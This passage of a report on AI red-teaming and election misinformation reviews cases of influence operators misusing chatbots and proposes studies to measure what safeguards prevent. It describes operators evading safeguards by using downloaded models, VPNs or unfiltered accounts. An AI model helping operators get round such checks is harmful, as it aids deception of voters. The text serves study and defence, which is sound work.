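How much harm a refusal prevents probably depends on the task. The Kenyan operator supplied the topics and talking points and used Claude to turn them into batches of 50 posts. A downloaded model could probably have done that well enough. The Malaysian operation used Claude to build software that managed about 1,000 fake accounts and targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Claude would probably have been harder to replace there, because the operators needed a model that could write and maintain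 a large program. Safeguards on agents that write software may therefore prevent more harm than safeguards on short posts, even though posts are much easier to test.

There is some evidence that switching to a downloaded model makes operators' work harder. The Russian and Iranian operators connected to ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, when they could have downloaded a model. They presumably found ChatGPT better or more convenient. But the companies can't see what operators do with a downloaded model, so they can't report how many switched or how much switching slowed them down.

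Switching to another model can also make an operation harder to find. The Russian operators' reports to their superiors described a fake think tank whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut helped get the operators caught. If OpenAI had driven them to a downloaded model a year earlier, it might never have seen those reports. Lantern should consider what information its investigators would lose if an operator left, though this doesn't mean it should comply with harmful requests.

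### Useful repairs or security theatre

In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, red teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, which is a strong reason to keep red-teaming. But none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. The companies also had no standard way to report whether their fixes had worked, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether the companies had dealt with the risks adequately.

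Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicting interests may stop an internal team from ever recommending that its company block a release. An outside team may be more willing to recommend blocking one but usually can't enforce the recommendation. They argue that public talk of red teaming currently does more to reassure regulators than to offer them a concrete solution.

Developers can fix many faults or restrict what the product does, so releasing a model after finding faults doesn't necessarily mean the testing was for show. The six exercises also date from 2023 or earlier, and Google has since held Gemini 4 Argon back from general access for two weeks. The missing evidence about repairs is a more serious problem, because a list of faults with no record of repairs would look much the same whether the company had fixed all of them or none.

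Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether red teaming works, and respond with lessons from testing more than 100 Microsoft products and case studies of a few of those operations. The case studies are good evidence that red teams find real faults, and some describe repairs, but they don't measure whether fewer people were harmed afterwards.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models and overlooks the wider systems in which people use them. In the Iranian case, for example, the harm depended partly on whether editors checked who their contributors were. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) finds that AI red teams often lack explicit accountability mechanisms. Lantern's company could name a person responsible for each fault, set a deadline for fixing it, and publish the share of fixes that passed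 a retest.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) points out that exercises usually end once the model produces something harmful, without testers checking whether anyone could use the output or what the same person could have done with a search engine. If an operator could copy a false news story from an existing website, Lantern may be right to refuse to write it, but the refusal prevents very little harm.

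Defenders of red teaming therefore have good evidence that it finds faults and some evidence that companies fix them, but little evidence about misuse after the fixes. This gap matters much less for Lantern's registration deadlines, where a correct answer directly benefits the voter, than when a company presents a high refusal rate as evidence that it has protected an election.

### Studies that could measure the benefit

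In a staged rollout, Lantern's company could turn on a new filter for a random half of its accounts and compare the two halves. If about 0.002 per cent of conversations broke the company's election policies, as Anthropic found for Claude, five million conversations without the filter would contain about 100 violations. If five million with the filter contained 70, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. With only one million conversations in each half, the expected counts would be 20 and 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

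The company would need to search all those conversations with an LLM judge separate from the filter, and pay people to check what it flagged. It would also have to leave half its accounts without the filter, which would be hard to defend in the last weeks of a campaign. An operator with 29 accounts, like the one in Bangladesh, would almost certainly have some in each half and could move all the work to the unfiltered ones. Introducing the filter one country at a time would make moving the work harder, but a few countries with different elections would give a much weaker comparison. Neither version would show whether operators who left had gone to another company.

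**Comparisons with and without AI.** OpenAI thought the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI had made some of the work easier. Linvill thought the Iranians had gained more than that, because ChatGPT helped them write articles that legitimate outlets were willing to publish. An experiment could test which view is closer to the truth.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people working without AI, an AI working without people, and people working with AI. People in the group without AI should still have search engines and other ordinary tools. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it:

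Uplift ratio = people with AI ÷ people without AI

Suppose researchers ask 60 people who are not fluent in English to each write an opinion article about an invented dispute, 30 with Lantern's help and 30 without. Volunteer editors decide which articles they would publish, without knowing who wrote them or how. If the editors accept 4 of the 30 articles written without Lantern and 12 of the 30 written with it, the ratio is 3. The researchers would also have Lantern write 30 articles alone. If the editors accepted 12 of those too, the writers' contributions would not have raised the acceptance rate.

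The ratio is infinite if the editors accept nothing from the group without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new capability. That is sensible, but in a group of 30 it could also happen by chance. If editors accept one article in 20 in the long run, they will still reject all 30 about a fifth of the time (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21).

Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be dangerous, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Such studies can take months, by which time the company may have released a newer model. They propose running human trials first, then using benchmark scores to predict the uplift from minor updates, with further trials only for spot checks and worrying predictions. The nine public evaluations they review concern weapons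 and cyber attacks, and none measures uplift in making misinformation.

An experiment with editors would take the time of 60 writers and several professionals, and it would need an ethics review. It wouldn't reproduce the persistence of a paid operator, who can pitch the same article to fifty outlets. It also couldn't show whether readers believed the articles. To test that, researchers could give the accepted articles to a separate group of participants, measure any change in their views, and tell them afterwards that the dispute was invented.

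**Shared incident data.** Companies already exchange some information, as the tip about Kenya shows. If they and outside researchers kept lists of operations in a common format, they could estimate how many operations none of them had found. Suppose company investigators find 30 operations, outside researchers separately find 20, and six are on both lists. The investigators found six of the researchers' 20 operations, or 30 per cent. If they also found 30 per cent of all operations, the total is about 100 (30 ÷ 0.3), and about 56 are on neither list.

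Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. Tips between the two groups would break that assumption, and so would conspicuous operations that both groups find easily. Both would make the estimated total too low. The groups could reduce the effect of tips by recording which operations each had found before they shared any.

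A useful record would also include which models the operators used, what the models refused, how far the material spread and whether the operators returned after a ban. Companies would need staff to maintain the records and lawyers to protect users' privacy. Publishing too much could teach operators how the companies catch them. The records would still contain little about people who gave up before starting a campaign, so they would be a better measure of the problem than of the benefit of testing.

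**Access for outside researchers.** Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98 per cent of respondents at leading AI laboratories agreed that companies should commission external red teams before releasing powerful models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) notes that there have been few attempts to run large outside testing programmes, despite broad support for them.

Outside researchers could supply the missing evidence about repairs. Lantern's company could give them its complete list of faults, the original test conversations and access to the old and new versions. The researchers could then check the repairs at launch and again six months later, using questions the developers had never seen. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* also recommends reasonable legal protection for people who test in good faith, so that they don't risk a lawsuit over what they find.

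The company would have to pay for secure access, remove personal information from the conversations and keep an old version of Lantern running. The researchers would learn whether the fixes kept working, but not what happened to a false story after someone copied it out of the chat. To learn that, they would also need data from social media platforms on who saw the story, and a comparable group of people who did not.
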